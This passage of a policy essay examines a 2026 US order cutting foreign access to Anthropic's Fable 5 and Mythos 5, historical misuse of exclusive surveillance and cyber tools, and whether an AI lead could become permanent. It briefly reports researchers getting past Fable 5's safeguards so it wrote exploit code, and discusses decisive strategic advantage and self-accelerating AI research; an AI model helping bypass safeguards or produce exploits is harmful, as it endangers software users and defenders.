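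Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. Both publications also doubt that answering a foreign user's question over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights and BIS had long advised that remote access to software was outside its rules.

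The public learned the factual reasons from other sources. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. He added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed the bypass could make a cyber weapon work.

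Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also wrote to the government that the models were good, but not "uniquely good", at finding flaws, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive for the order, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. A foreign government that wanted to challenge the order could not have been sure which concern to answer.

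On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls, as well as the foreign staff of those partners and of Anthropic. American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

Anthropic says the dispute ended after it worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. The order thus ended with an understanding between Anthropic and the US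 government. Other governments had no part in it, although most of the people the order targeted were their citizens.

### Whether others could do without the models

In June 2026 they mostly could, because the models had been on the market for three days and the order did not affect any other Anthropic model. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model that "got switched off by a foreign government", though any such pilot of Fable 5 had barely begun.

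Cybersecurity is the most plausible exception. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, a defender without it may be at a serious disadvantage against an attacker who has something similar. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had set back allies' cyber capabilities.

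Dependence can also grow quickly. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had used Fable 5, told a court that the order had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Litigants tend to exaggerate, but the British law firm Mishcon de Reya also stresses how quickly and deeply organisations are building frontier models into their work. The premise that others cannot do without frontier AI was weak in June 2026, but it will be much stronger if hospitals, banks and power companies reorganise their work around these models.

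### Whether others could contest the order

Americans contested the order within days. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions about his legal authority, his evidence and the criteria for lifting the restriction. They also asked whether other models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, had to answer questions at a congressional budget hearing. He said that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

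The formal route of appeal is weaker. *Appeals and Judicial Review*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows any person "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS action to appeal within 45 days. The rules do not limit appeals to Americans, so a foreign customer might have qualified. But the appeal goes to the Under Secretary, who heads the bureau that administers the controls and reports to the Secretary who signed the June letter. The Under Secretary has no fixed deadline, the decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. The statute behind these rules, which FindLaw reproduces, also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires US agencies to consult the public and lets courts review their decisions. Someone can still sue by arguing that an agency exceeded its statutory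 powers, as Legion did, but the government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees.

Allied governments had to rely on persuasion. The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder. Chandler (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the EU lobbied Washington for exemptions. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but British users still lost access to it. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the US government were still discussing how soon Glasswing's international partners could have Mythos 5.

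By Bovens's standard, Commerce was somewhat accountable at home. Members of Congress could question it, a court could in principle strike the order down, and voters could eventually punish the administration. It was barely accountable abroad, because no foreign government could demand reasons, bring the case before an independent forum or impose a penalty that the rules recognised. Foreigners benefited from the American protests only because some Americans wanted the same thing. A future order that spared US customers, for example because developers had learned to verify nationality, might provoke far less opposition in Washington while doing the same damage abroad.

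An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, proposes that Congress require written determinations, strict time limits and judicial review for emergency restrictions on AI. These requirements would give foreign users clearer reasons for the restrictions, but those users would have a real say only if the law also let them bring a case.

### Whether others had an exit

Customers could switch to another model the same evening, and Anthropic's tests suggest they would have lost little on many tasks. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos but had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. This is good evidence against the claim that excluded states have no alternative.

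OpenAI is also an American company. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it said that it was limiting the release of its next models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A European customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would have escaped the order against Anthropic but would still have depended on the same government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canada's Prime Minister, Mark Carney, said after the shutdown that it was never a good idea to have only one option. A second option would protect customers against Washington only if it came from outside the United States.

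The best alternatives for excluded states are Chinese open-weight models, which the cybersecurity experts described as only months behind the best American ones. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, so these models are the strongest evidence that excluded states have an alternative. They would be less useful if China joined the club and stopped its companies from publishing weights. A stricter regime would need roughly that to work, so it would have to remove the alternative that makes the present arrangement tolerable. Mishcon de Reya adds that no British model competes with Fable 5 and that the gap will not close quickly. Several governments have looked harder for domestic alternatives since the shutdown, though the EU had presented its plan for technological sovereignty before then.

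The United States may influence how others behave even if it never uses this power again. A government that expects to need a favour may soften a law before anyone asks it to, much as the slave drops plans that might annoy his master. The Commission spokesperson who hoped for Mythos access also insisted that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", but smaller states with fewer alternatives might find it harder to take that position.

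States that lost access got it back after 18 days and suffered little, so the order is weak evidence of lasting harm. It is better evidence of domination, because the United States withdrew a technology worldwide in an afternoon and restored it on terms it negotiated with the supplier. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about this dependence but "never really felt" it.

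### The case for a dominant power

Supporters of restricting frontier AI to a few states can accept the republican argument and still maintain that the alternative is worse. If anyone could obtain a model capable of designing a pandemic, everyone would be subject to the will of whoever held one, which is also domination. The republican argument therefore favours restrictions over which those excluded have some control, not uncontrolled proliferation. Whether states can build such restrictions depends on the institutions available.

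Hegemonic stability theory gives a more positive reason to accept a dominant power. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Some country had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, lend during the downturn and supply cash in a panic. Smaller countries had little reason to take on these costs, since each could hope that another would pay. A dominant country gains enough from stability to provide it even if others contribute nothing. Similarly, the United States might pay for testing models, tracking chips and catching smugglers, which would make Brazil safer from an engineered virus without Brazil spending anything.

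The analogy works well for safety but less well for access. A hegemon that prevents a pandemic protects everybody, but it can give chips and models to some countries and withhold them from others. The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a dominant state may also force others to pay for an order that mainly benefits itself. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can go on cooperating through institutions after the dominant power has declined, so the order may not need a hegemon forever. Kindleberger's argument is about what other states receive, but even a generous hegemon can dominate them in Pettit's sense if they have no control over what they receive.

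### Whether a leader has reason to bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a reply that does address control. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that wins a major war often does better to limit its own power through institutions that give weaker states a voice than to dominate or abandon them. He calls this strategic restraint. Weaker states accept the order because they have less to fear, and the leader spends less on enforcing it. The rules may also keep serving the leader's interests after its power declines. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to its allies through NATO and the economic institutions founded at Bretton Woods. He thinks democracies' promises of restraint are more believable because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

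If a club bound itself in this way, excluded states would have more than its goodwill to rely on. But the leader must have a reason to do it. A simple model, which is not Ikenberry's own, helps show when it would. Let g be what the leader gains each year from a free hand, v the yearly value of other states' cooperation, q the chance that it loses its lead, and s what favourable rules would save it in that case. Restraint pays when:

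v + qs > g

Suppose a leading state gains 8 from acting without restraint. Restraint brings it cooperation worth 6, plus protection worth 20 if it loses its lead, which has a 20% chance of happening. Restraint is then worth 10, so the state does better with it. If AI reduces the value of cooperation to 2 and the chance of losing the lead to 5%, restraint is worth only 3 and the state does better without it. These numbers are invented, but AI could plausibly reduce both the value of cooperation and the chance of losing the lead. A state with enough automated labour and weapons would have less need of foreign workers, markets and troops, and a state whose lead became permanent would not need protection against losing it.

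The United States has not reached that point. It needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and its AI companies earn money from foreign customers. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff could keep out the researchers the American lead depends on. He also thinks the government wanted a quick settlement with Anthropic because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the US AI industry. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that the cutoff added to the distrust already leading other governments to seek their own technology. Ikenberry expects consequences like these to restrain a leader, and they may help explain why the order lasted only 18 days.

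But they did not prevent the order. Anthropic's account of how the dispute ended lists several commitments by the company to the US government, but no new limits on the government's power and no promise to consult allies next time. This suggests that needing others' cooperation is not enough to make a leading state consult them. It does not refute Ikenberry, because his theory is about leading states that have bound themselves through institutions, and no institution bound the United States here. States that want a say in the rules for frontier AI are more likely to get one while the United States still needs their factories, customers and researchers. They would also need rules that the United States could not easily abandon once that dependence ended.

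## How great powers have used exclusive surveillance and cyber capabilities

Pettit objects to unchecked power however it is used. Many critics of a frontier AI club also predict that its members would misuse their position. Surveillance and cyberattacks are a good test of that prediction, because a few states have been able to read messages or break into machines in ways their targets could neither match nor detect. Here, misuse means going well beyond a publicly stated aim or seriously harming bystanders.

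Each of these states had a large advantage over particular targets, not a worldwide monopoly. They nearly always used that advantage, often against friendly governments. The greatest damage, however, involved a tool that its owner had lost control of.

### Crypto AG

For decades, more than 120 countries bought machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG to encrypt the messages of their diplomats, soldiers and spies. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly owned the company from 1970. It drew on an internal CIA history and a German account, which officials in both countries did not dispute. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) reports that the two agencies paid $5.75 million for the company. Even before the sale, its founder had let the National Security Agency (NSA), the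 US electronic surveillance agency, decide which countries received machines the NSA could break.

After 1970 the owners influenced the company's hiring, weakened its encryption and chose its sales targets. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Iran-Iraq War, American spies could read 80 to 90% of the Iranian messages they intercepted.

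They also eavesdropped on Egypt during the 1978 peace talks at Camp David and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War. Italy, Greece and Turkey, all NATO members, were customers. German officials complained that the Americans wanted to sell rigged machines to almost anyone they could deceive, ally or not. Most people expect an intelligence service to spy on Iran during a hostage crisis, but selling rigged machines to allies is harder to defend.

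The machines also let the CIA follow Operation Condor, in which South American secret police forces kidnapped and murdered their opponents abroad. Condor's victims included the former Chilean ambassador Orlando Letelier, who was killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976. As Kornbluh points out, the intercepts remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether US officials knew enough to prevent such killings.

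Switzerland did not stop the operation, though it should have been able to because the company was on its territory. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel), explains why. Swiss foreign intelligence learned in 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The service used this knowledge to read foreign messages and did not tell its ministers. Federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without establishing who owned the company. When the delegation examined cryptology in 2007 and 2009, nobody mentioned Crypto AG. According to Swissinfo, the ministers in office when the report appeared had found out only in autumn 2019.

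Suspicion limited the operation. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who knew nothing of the scheme. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts in the publicity that followed, though Iran itself soon resumed buying. The BND feared exposure and sold its share to the CIA in 1993 for $17 million. The CIA ran the operation alone until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. By then, cheap encryption software had taken much of the market.

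The Swiss parliament's Control Delegation (GPDel) concluded that the Swiss government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers, because it could not check or influence their designs. A state that uses a foreign AI model over the internet is even less able to check it, since it never receives the weights.

### The Snowden disclosures and Section 702

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents describing how the agency obtained data from US internet companies, tapped international cables and collected the phone records of millions of Americans. US officials defended these programmes mainly as protection against terrorism, but the documents also showed that the NSA had spied on Brazil's President Dilma Rousseff and its state oil company, Petrobras. The Guardian, citing a memo, reported that the agency had monitored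 the phones of 35 world leaders, and Der Spiegel reported that it had targeted the mobile phone of the German Chancellor, Angela Merkel. Miller recounts that after Germany left Crypto AG, one BND officer had wondered whether his country was still among the few whose communications the Americans did not read, and the Merkel report showed that it was not.

The main legal basis for collecting data from US companies is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress introduced it in 2008 to legalise a wiretapping programme that had begun after the attacks of September 2001, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). A special court approves the general scope and rules of collection once a year. Intelligence agencies then choose the targets, and US companies must hand over those targets' messages. Targets must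 be foreigners whom the agencies believe to be outside the United States.

Section 702 surveillance had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to an official estimate in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The official figure for 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures, was about 89,000. The scandal did not shrink the programme, though part of the increase may reflect people communicating more online.

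Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. Existing court orders still allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to the Banner and Backbone newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which relays The Intercept's reporting.

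The dispute in Congress is mostly about protecting Americans. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies store that message too, and reformers want them to obtain a warrant before searching for it. That reform would not protect foreigners abroad. Pressure at home seems to have had some effect, as the FBI reports that its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. These figures may be undercounts. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy article in Homeland Security News Wire, describes an unpublished ruling that criticised agencies for looking up Americans with filter tools without logging this as a search.

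Foreigners can do little about American surveillance in US courts. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover a foreigner's property abroad. In February 2013, four months before Snowden's disclosures, it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by American lawyers, journalists and human rights groups. Because the surveillance was secret, they could not show that the government had intercepted their messages, and the court did not rule on whether the programme was lawful.

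### Stuxnet

In 2010 a small Belarusian security company, VirusBlokAda, found a computer worm, now known as Stuxnet, on a customer's machines in Iran. Researchers worked out that it was meant to damage the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm in a programme that began in 2006 and continued under two presidents. Neither government has officially admitted this.

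The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The worm also spread far beyond the plant. By September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 40% of them outside Iran. The infected computers outside the plant suffered little harm because the worm's designers had made it act only on equipment set up like the plant's centrifuge halls. Of these operations, Stuxnet comes closest to restrained use, because it served both governments' announced policy of stopping Iran from getting nuclear weapons and largely spared bystanders.

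Before the Stuxnet worm was used, the only checks on it were internal and secret, and it lost most of its value once outsiders found it. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and also built up its own cyber forces. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with attacks on 46 financial institutions between 2011 and 2013. According to a 2013 NSA memo, Iran had learned from attacks on its own systems.

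### EternalBlue and the disclosure of flaws

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it to gather foreign intelligence for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016, and nobody has publicly established who its members were. After EternalBlue was stolen, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. The group published the tool a month later, before many organisations had installed the fix.

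In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to about 150 countries, locking computers and demanding ransoms. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The Department of Health later put the cost to the health service at £92 million.

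A month after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies. Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time, confirmed to Wired that a White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. NotPetya used EternalBlue but could also spread by other means, so it would probably have done a lot of damage without it.

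The NSA may have used EternalBlue carefully, since there is no public evidence that its own use harmed bystanders. The damage came from its decision to leave a flaw in millions of other people's computers and its failure to keep the flaw secret. Others may have known the secret before the theft became public. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group was using related NSA tools by March 2016, and suspected that the group had copied them from an NSA attack. A club that kept dangerous AI models for its own use would run a similar risk of theft.

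The US government decides which flaws to report to the manufacturer through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its current rules in November 2017, five months after NotPetya. A board compares a flaw's intelligence value with the danger of leaving it unfixed. The board includes the intelligence agencies as well as the Commerce and Treasury departments, which have more reason to favor disclosure, but the NSA runs its secretariat. Foreign governments have no seat, although a flaw in Windows exposes their citizens too. The rules also exempt some flaws that the government has promised a supplier or partner it will keep secret.

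In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the security flaws that went through its review. That figure does not show how long the agency used them first, or how dangerous the rest were. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but the number it withheld is still secret.

A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 secret exploits gives some idea of the risk. The researchers estimated that others find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. If that rate stays constant, the share that becomes public within five years is:

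1 − (1 − 0.057)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 25%

An agency can reasonably expect any one flaw to stay secret for five years, but if it holds 100, it should expect about 25 to be exposed in that time. This estimate excludes theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue, and flaws that rivals find but don't disclose.

### Chinese and Russian operations

China and Russia have also exploited positions of trust or technical advantage. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night from 2012 to 2017. The building was a gift from China, a Chinese state company had built it, and Chinese suppliers had installed its network. China called the report absurd. If the report is accurate, the case is the closest Chinese equivalent to Crypto AG, because the customers trusted the supplier and lacked the expertise to check. The African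 Union ended the arrangement by installing its own servers.

A more recent Chinese operation exploited American surveillance systems. US law requires phone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can wiretap suspects. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to Chinese intelligence, broke into several of these companies and reached some of their wiretapping systems. By August 2025 the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries. China denies responsibility. US investigators exposed the campaign, but officials have struggled to confirm that the hackers are gone.

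Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, used a spying tool called Snake for nearly 20 years. According to the US Justice Department, the agency stole documents with it from computers in at least 50 countries, including computers belonging to NATO governments and journalists. In May 2023 the FBI and foreign partners disabled the tool on infected machines. Hackers from a Russian military intelligence unit cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and US prosecutors later charged officers of that unit with releasing the NotPetya malware.

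Neither country's courts, legislature or press publicly forced the government to stop. China has also moved in the opposite direction from the American disclosure rules. Since September 2021, it has required companies there to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, and Atlantic Council researchers found in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with the state security service. Most of the evidence about both countries comes from their victims and rivals, who have reasons to publicise it and seldom disclose their own operations.

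### Control of a network hub

Some of these operations required no break-in, because the data already passed through American companies. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks tend to develop hubs, because new members gain most by joining where others already are. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and government bodies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

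One well-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After September 2001, the US Treasury secretly ordered SWIFT to hand over records from its data centre in the United States to trace terrorist money. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then arranged to keep messages between European banks out of the American data centre, and in February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an agreement that would have let the Treasury keep receiving them.

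A new agreement later that year required the EU police agency, Europol, to check each American request. Europol's data protection supervisors soon found that the requests were too vague to check properly and that Europol had approved them all. The agreement gave Europe a formal say that at first made little difference.

The United States has also used SWIFT to isolate Iran. In 2012 the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT, and the EU, which had its own dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, ordered the network to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks. They returned in 2016 after a nuclear agreement. When the Trump administration left that agreement and restored sanctions in 2018, the EU objected and passed a law that forbade European companies to comply with them. But losing access to the US market would have hurt SWIFT more than a European fine, so it suspended several Iranian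 banks.

Europe hosts SWIFT's headquarters and has most of the regulatory authority over the network, but it could not protect its own policy on Iran. The payment channel it set up for trade with Iran completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. China and Russia have built their own payment-messaging systems, but neither has come close to replacing SWIFT.

A frontier model that runs on its developer's servers could become a similar hub. The developer can see what customers ask, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the US government can cut off their access. Chips work mainly as a chokepoint, because their maker does not automatically learn how buyers use them.

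### Which checks worked

Reform began mainly because of leaks. Without Edward Snowden's disclosures, few of the people whose data the NSA collected would have had grounds to complain. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the practice a few weeks later. This reform mainly protected people in the United States.

Allies' anger led the United States to promise limits on its surveillance. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington, and Germany and Brazil sponsored a UN resolution on privacy. In January 2014 President Obama extended some privacy safeguards to foreigners and said that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason. He made the rule himself and kept the right to decide when it applied. Some of the anger was hypocritical, since the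 German parliament's oversight panel later found that the BND had spied on EU and NATO partners.

European courts achieved more because they could threaten trade with a market that US companies need. A state without such a market could not have obtained the same concessions. The EU's highest court struck down the legal basis for sending personal data to US companies in 2015, and in 2020 did the same to its replacement, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. To restore the flow of data, President Biden tightened surveillance rules in 2022 and created a review court inside the Justice Department, which hears complaints from people in approved countries but does not tell them whether the government spied on them. The arrangement survived a challenge at the EU's General Court in September 2025, although President Trump had removed most members of the US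 privacy oversight board that January.

Technology companies responded to Edward Snowden's disclosures by encrypting more data. Google began to encrypt traffic between its data centres, and in 2016 WhatsApp gave about a billion users end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company itself from reading their messages. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, said that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Companies can still hand over details such as who contacted whom, and files for which they hold the key. Encryption may also protect AI users less well, because a model has to process a question in readable form to answer it, and the operator can read the question too unless special hardware prevents this.

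An exclusive capability becomes less useful as rivals catch up, but this does not always make anyone safer. Iran's new cyber forces, for example, attacked American banks. Still, their growth gave the United States a reason to fix software flaws that others might find, which also helps people in third countries.

The table lists the checks that exposed, slowed or ended each operation. It leaves out single attacks such as the Ukrainian blackout.

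| Case | Checks from inside the holding states | Checks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | German withdrawal | Iran's arrest of a salesman, followed by cancelled contracts |
| NSA surveillance | Snowden's leak; US limits on phone records; encryption by US companies, which also hurt Crypto AG | German and Brazilian protests; EU court rulings |
| Stuxnet | None | Discovery by a Belarusian company |
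| EternalBlue | NSA warning to Microsoft; published disclosure rules | None |
| SWIFT | None | European Parliament's vote; Chinese and Russian alternatives |
| African Union headquarters | None | New servers |
| Salt Typhoon | None | US investigation |
| Snake | None | FBI removal |

Nine of these 15 checks came from outside the states that held the capability. Where the United States held it, alone or with partners, six checks were internal and six were external. All three checks on China and Russia were external. Others might count differently, for example by treating encryption as an international effort, but an open society clearly gave foreigners some protection that a closed one did not. The protection was partial, because the German withdrawal from Crypto AG and the limits on phone records did almost nothing for foreigners.

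Most of the checks also came late. The CIA had owned Crypto AG for 22 years when Iran arrested the salesman, and the FSB used Snake for almost as long. Only the disclosure process regularly requires a government to consider other people's interests before it acts, and that government's own officials make the decision.

### How far the evidence goes

These operations are known because somebody leaked, stole or discovered them. They show that states misuse such capabilities but not how often, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many capabilities states have held. If capabilities are usually exposed because they were misused, the public record could make misuse look more common than it is. It could also make misuse look less common, since Crypto AG stayed largely hidden for half a century and other operations may never come to light.

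Most of the known uses fell far short of catastrophe. Governments lost secrets, Iran lost centrifuges and companies lost billions of dollars, but none of these states used its advantage to conquer another. Some uses probably did good. Crypto intercepts showed Libyan officials congratulating themselves on the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), the US government credits Section 702 with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily briefing. The cases are therefore fairly strong evidence that members of an AI club would use the technology to spy on their partners, but much weaker evidence that they would use it to subjugate them. A more powerful technology might tempt them to go further, but past surveillance cannot show whether it would.

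Restraint is harder to document, because a decision not to attack leaves no victim and rarely a public record. The United States did not use an atomic bomb between Nagasaki and the first Soviet test in 1949, and this restraint is famous only because everyone knew the country had the bomb. A less familiar case, which became public by chance, is a cyberattack that US planners prepared in 2003 to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the invasion of Iraq. The New York Times reported six years later that the Bush administration held back because officials feared the damage would spread to banks in the Middle East, Europe and the United States.

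## Whether an AI lead can become permanent

American spy agencies' advantages over other countries faded as customers and rivals adapted. If a lead in frontier AI fades in the same way, excluded states will have to live under a club's power for a limited time. Otherwise, later generations in those states will live under it too, because of a choice the club's founders made.

### Large, growing and irreversible leads

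A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all its rivals combined. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought, a research organisation, quotes his definition in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) as advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder can keep its position indefinitely.

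The stricter definition adds lock-in, an arrangement that nobody can change, from outside or from within. Lock-in can occur without a dominant state. Under the United Nations Charter, for example, five countries have a veto in the Security Council, and each can block any amendment to the Charter, so the other members cannot remove the veto, however many of them want to. They could still leave and found another organisation, so the lock-in is incomplete. A state could also be dominant without lock-in, if it held a decisive strategic advantage for a year and then let it lapse.

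A lead can also be large without growing. The United States is far ahead in compute, but other countries could narrow the gap by spending more. A lead widens by itself if being ahead helps the leader progress faster than its followers. It becomes irreversible only when followers cannot catch up by any means, including an alliance, theft or war, so evidence that a lead is widening does not show that it will last.

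### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

According to the argument for a self-widening lead, a capable model helps researchers at AI companies write code, run experiments and find better training methods. They use those methods to train the next model sooner, and it helps them more than the last one did. If each round takes less time than the one before, the leader makes more progress in each six months than in the previous six, so a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the work that coding agents already do at AI companies as an early stage of this process.

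If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader's models 2<sup>L/d</sup> times as capable as the follower's. The table shows the result for a six-month lead.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 4 months | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 8 |
| 1 month | 64 |

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), cites research in which recent improvements in AI software had about the same effect as doubling compute every six months. The same research suggests that automating AI research could shorten the doubling time to one or two months. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an EA Forum post, uses the Tour de France to explain a similar effect in economics. The leading cyclist reaches a downhill stretch and speeds up first, so a gap of a few seconds comes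 to cover much more road.

The calculation assumes that capability is a quantity that can double. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, but a state whose models handle tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as powerful.

It also assumes that the fast growth lasts. Suppose that capability normally doubles every four months, and that a breakthrough lets it double every month for two months before growth returns to normal. A leader six months ahead would go from 2.8 times the follower's capability to 8 times. Once the follower had gone through the same two months of fast growth, six months after the leader, the ratio would fall back to 2.8.

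The most important assumption is that the follower moves along the same curve as the leader. If it does, it stays exactly six months behind, however large the multiple becomes, and in six months it will have everything the leader has today. The multiple shows how much the leader might do in the meantime. A follower with fewer chips could fall further behind. If its capability doubled every five months and the leader's every four, the time it would need to reach the leader's current level would grow from about seven and a half months to more than thirteen in two years. But if copying allowed the follower to double every three months, it would catch up in a year and a half.

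### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Let r be the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and e the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more capability. The acceleration is self-sustaining when:

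r × e × c > 1

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute to reach the same level. Research inputs have also roughly tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and this gives a value of about 6.5 for c. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the true figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared:

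1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

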